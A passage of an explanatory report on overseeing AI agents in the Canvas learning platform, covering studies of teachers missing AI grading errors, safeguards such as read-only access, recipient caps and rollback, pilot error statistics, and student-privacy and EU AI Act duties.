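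On March 24, Instructure postponed the release of the redesigned approval screen to March 25. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-30* (2026) do not mention the screen, so it is unclear whether it shipped or was delayed again. The agent already had an approval step, so the delay affected only the redesign. An administrator can find out which version a school has by asking the agent to edit a page in a test course.

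The overwrite warning would help with a mistake like replacing last year's slides. But the March 23 notes do not mention the records behind a draft, the old values or the effect on students. An instructor may have to look these up in another window, and probably won't if they're in a hurry.

Instructure's descriptions also leave some doubt about how often the agent asks for approval. Its list of the agent's limits says users approve all changes before students see them, but *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent*, an undated Instructure product page, says only that the agent "checks in at key points". A school can test this by requesting two messages and a new due date in one prompt, then counting the approval requests.

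Instructure's *How to write a great prompt for IgniteAI Agent* suggests splitting jobs such as messaging students about missing work into two prompts. The instructor first asks which students haven't submitted an assignment, then asks the agent to message them. This lets the instructor correct the list before the agent messages anyone.

### Whether teachers catch the errors

The largest experiment with teachers found that they often correct errors only partly. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with five answers, each labeled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw a version with four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, while others saw a version with only one, for which it was 2. The researchers told each teacher that the proposed mark came from either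 a colleague or an AI system, chosen at random, and then asked what mark the work deserved.

When the proposed mark was three points too low, the teachers' own marks were still wrong by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. About half of the error remained, even though the teachers could see which answers were correct. When the proposed mark was too high, whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI made no detectable difference.

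Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the error 22% larger for harsh marks, based on a regression estimate of 0.3 points. The simple averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%, so the label's effect is fairly modest. But it falls on students who have already lost marks unfairly. It was also strongest among younger, highly educated and tech-confident teachers, who may be the most likely to use an agent.

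In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, describes "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work" as the standard reassurance. The experiment weakens that reassurance, but each teacher saw only one exercise, and no real student's mark depended on the result. Teachers might take more care with their own students' work, or less care after marking dozens of essays.

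A smaller experiment measured how often people catch individual errors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 paid online participants to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. An AI label was right for 16 of every 20 items. The table shows accuracy on the other four, along with the tutors' average time per item:

| What participants saw | Tutors correct | Online participants correct | Tutors' time per item |
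|---|---|---|---|
| No AI label | 48% | 46% | 6.7 seconds |
| A wrong AI label | 34% | 25% | 5.9 seconds |
| A wrong AI label with written reasons | 25% | 20% | 10.3 seconds |

The times are averages over all items, including those the AI got right. Written reasons made people slower and more likely to accept a wrong label, so an approval screen that only adds the agent's explanation could make review worse. Source records, by contrast, let the instructor check the agent's claim.

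When judging praise, the AI was right 80% of the time, while tutors who saw its labels were right 70% to 73% of the time. Using the AI's labels without the tutors would have raised average accuracy. But judging praise is partly a matter of opinion, and people may do better at noticing that a student listed as failing has a passing score.

#### Approval in everyday use

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) studied teachers using a feedback tool that works with Moodle and Google Classroom. The 117 teachers accepted 77.8% of the model's 1,349 feedback drafts without changes, and 57 of them never edited a draft.

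The teachers may not have been careless, because nobody counted the errors and many drafts may have been fine. They also had some reason to read the student's work, since they had to label each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the model wrote its feedback. An instructor who approves an agent's message may never open the student's work.

In *PyEvalAI* (2025), tutors rechecked every mark an AI had given on a set of numerical exercises and changed 95 of 277 scores (34%). That is higher than the 22% of drafts that teachers edited, but the tools and tasks differ, so the difference can't be used to estimate how many errors those teachers missed.

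None of these studies varied the number of items each person had to review, so they don't show how workload affects error detection. Reading 120 personal messages for 30 seconds each takes an hour. Reading them for six seconds each takes 12 minutes, but six seconds is hardly enough time to check a grade against the gradebook. If six of the messages contained errors and the instructor caught 34% of them, as the tutors did with wrong labels, about four would still reach students.

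### Making review more effective

The pilot described in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) offers some support for human approval, because teachers did not treat the AI's output as final and stepped in when its comments and grades disagreed. Teachers can see that kind of contradiction on the screen, but it is much harder to spot a message that is consistent but based on last year's quiz.

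Following a good model is often sensible. *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* reports that teachers classified exam questions by Bloom's level more accurately with help from a model that was right 95% of the time. This improves average accuracy, but an approval step has to catch the 5% of questions that the model gets wrong.

Warnings about AI errors may help a little. In a classification experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned later said they had noticed some errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not been warned. Noticing some errors is much easier than catching every one, but adding a warning takes almost no effort.

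Telling teachers to distrust the agent could backfire. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts online made less effort when an AI was confident, but gave its predictions too little weight overall. Some reviewers may therefore approve mistakes the agent makes with high confidence and also overrule its correct answers.

The instructor's time is better spent where mistakes matter most. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting the AI's full-credit marks and having people grade partly correct or ambiguous answers. Most of the remaining errors will then favor students, although an undeserved full mark can hide a misconception. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) recommends human judgment for students near grade boundaries.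 Its AI marks averaged 0.68 higher than the instructor's, a difference too small to matter for most students but enough that it could move a few across a boundary.

A school could measure how well approval works by adding known errors to the queue and having the software block them even if the instructor approves them. If the instructor catches 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%.

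An instructor who speeds up review by only approving summaries will know less about what to teach next week, and error rates don't measure that loss. In a 2026 opinion piece for Campus Technology, *AI Can Save Educators Time. Here's What It Shouldn't Take Away*, Cristi Ford argues that reading student work helps teachers find misconceptions and adjust their lessons.

### Safeguards for each kind of action

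Because people miss errors, an instructor also needs safeguards that work when nobody notices anything. The time costs below are rough estimates for a class of 120:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Any change or message by the agent | Wrong analysis that the instructor acts on | The instructor makes every change by hand |
| Drafts | Wrong text or recipients, if the instructor notices | Errors the screen doesn't reveal | About an hour for 120 personal messages |
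| Hidden grades | Students seeing a wrong mark before someone checks it | Wrong marks that nobody corrects | Students wait longer for their marks |
| A cap on recipients | A private warning sent to the whole class | A message to one wrong student | One more approval for a large mailing |
| A test course | Wrong settings, such as the points scale or late penalty | Problems found only in real records | An hour or two, repeated after major updates |
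| A log | Nothing directly, but it identifies the affected students | Changes made outside the logged software | Very little once it is running |
| Rollback | Lasting damage to marks, dates and pages | Messages that students have already read | Minutes if the software saved the old values |

Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* advises staff to choose the lowest level of autonomy that meets the need. For an LMS, this means an agent that only answers questions about the gradebook shouldn't be able to change it. A read-only connector is enough, ideally with a short-lived token.

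Administrators can limit access too. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-02-19* (2026) list the agent's permission as off by default, and Instructure suggests starting with particular departments, programs or courses. According to Releasebot's *Instructure Release Notes* (2026), Canvas's May 2026 release also removed user-generated tokens, which outside connectors use, from free teacher accounts.

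Canvas lets instructors hide an assignment's marks until they choose to post them. The instructor should turn this on before the agent enters any marks, because hiding a mark later won't help a student who has already seen it. An agent that searches the gradebook for students at risk may still read the hidden marks, so the instructor should finish checking the marks before the agent sends any warnings.

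A cap on recipients can be simple. If an instructor expects to warn roughly five students, the software could stop any private message addressed to more than ten people or to a whole course. A low cap causes little inconvenience, as long as the instructor can raise it for an ordinary class reminder.

Xavier University's *Canvas IgniteAI* directs instructors to practice in Canvas's Beta environment, which students can't access. Canvas resets Beta every week, so instructors should save any work they want to keep. A test course should include cases that agents get wrong, such as two students with the same name, a blank grade and an old quiz with the same title as a current one.

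#### Undoing a change

To undo a change, the software needs a record of the old value, the new value, the time of the change and the account that made it. Releasebot lists a reminder to back up courses and grades among the features in Canvas's October 2026 release. A backup made just before a bulk change is more useful than one from the previous month.

Restoring a whole backup can cause new errors. Suppose the agent enters 58 for an essay on Monday, and the instructor changes the mark to 75 after re-marking it on Tuesday. If someone restores Monday morning's gradebook on Wednesday, the 75 disappears. The software should restore an old value only if the record still contains the value the agent entered, and refer any other records to the instructor.

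Version history also helps people find errors after approval. Liu and colleagues kept their course materials in Git, which records every change to a file, and used that record to find out how many of the approved answers later needed repair.

### How much a successful pilot proves

Suppose an agent handles 60 cases in a pilot without an error. This doesn't mean that its error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of 60 correct cases in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the pilot leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

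(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 4.9%

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.0%

Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives a quick approximation of the upper limit. If the instructor finds one error in the 60 cases, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

Even a rate of 1% is too high for some jobs. If an agent sends 120 independent messages and each has a 1% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is:

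1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

On average, 1.2 of the messages would be wrong, so an agent that passed a 300-case pilot could still make a mistake in most mailings to a class of this size.

Messages from the same request are often not independent. If the agent sends 20 reminders based on one quiz, it has chosen a quiz only once. A pilot with three such requests contains 60 messages but only three tests of whether the agent picks the right quiz. Even if it picks correctly all three times, an error rate of up to 63% remains plausible. A pilot should include many separate requests, and the school should repeat at least part of it when the vendor changes the model.

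After the pilot, an instructor might check a random 12 of every 120 messages. If one message is wrong, the chance of finding it is 10%. If six are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 48%. Random checks can reveal a frequent problem after a few mailings, but they won't reliably catch a single wrong message.

### Legal duties

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), in force since 1974, covers schools and universities that receive money from the Department of Education. They generally need written consent to disclose identifiable student records. One exception lets them share records with a contractor that does work their own staff would otherwise do, provided they directly control how the contractor uses the records.

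Stanford University tells staff not to use outside companies' agents with sensitive data unless a university-approved agreement covers them. An instructor who connects a personal chatbot account to Canvas may have no such agreement. FERPA also matters when an agent sends one student's grade to another, because the instructor's approval doesn't replace the consent of the student whose grade is shared.

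The EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including when schools use the results to steer students' learning. This category probably covers an agent that marks essays, and may cover one that assigns remedial work based on its own assessment. It probably doesn't cover an agent that only reformats pages. The category excludes some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people.

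A school that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell students when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. The Act mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, so an approval button alone is unlikely to be enough.

The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. Schools should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to them. The Act's ban on AI that infers students' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, has applied since February 2, 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

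Since May 25, 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Failing a student could be such a decision. The exceptions include explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions that a law authorizes. Under the first two, the student can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

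A decision may still fall under this rule if a person approves it only superficially. European data-protection authorities advise that human involvement must be meaningful, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A court might apply the same reasoning to an instructor who approves every mark an agent proposes.

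### Corrections and appeals

A student who thinks a mark is wrong may need a correction or an appeal. If the instructor gave an essay 85 but the gradebook shows 8.5, the record is wrong and someone should correct it at once. If the gradebook correctly shows the instructor's mark of 58 but the student believes the essay deserves 75, the student is challenging an academic judgment, which is a matter for appeal.

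In the US, FERPA lets students ask a school to amend inaccurate records and gives them a right to a hearing if it refuses, but they can't use this process to dispute the judgment behind a correctly recorded grade. In the 2017 case *Nowak*, the EU's Court of Justice held that exam answers are personal data. It said that candidates could use their right to correct personal data if, for example, the examiners had mixed up two people's scripts, but not to change a wrong answer.

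To correct a recording error, staff need the original mark and the log. They should also check whether the same run affected other students, so that each student doesn't have to report the error separately.

By the time staff correct a wrong mark, the agent may have sent a warning, assigned remedial work or locked the next lesson because of it. Staff should reverse these actions too, and tell each affected student privately what was wrong and what has changed. If a student missed a deadline because of the error, the school should consider extending it.

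When a student appeals a mark, someone who did not approve it should assess the work against the rubric, ideally without seeing the original mark. Asking the same model again, or a second one, is a poor substitute because either may repeat the error. A person who can change the mark should explain the decision to the student.

Sometimes nobody knows at first whether the agent misjudged the work or recorded the mark wrongly. Staff can find out by comparing the gradebook with the agent's saved list of marks. If the two match, the student may still have grounds for an appeal.
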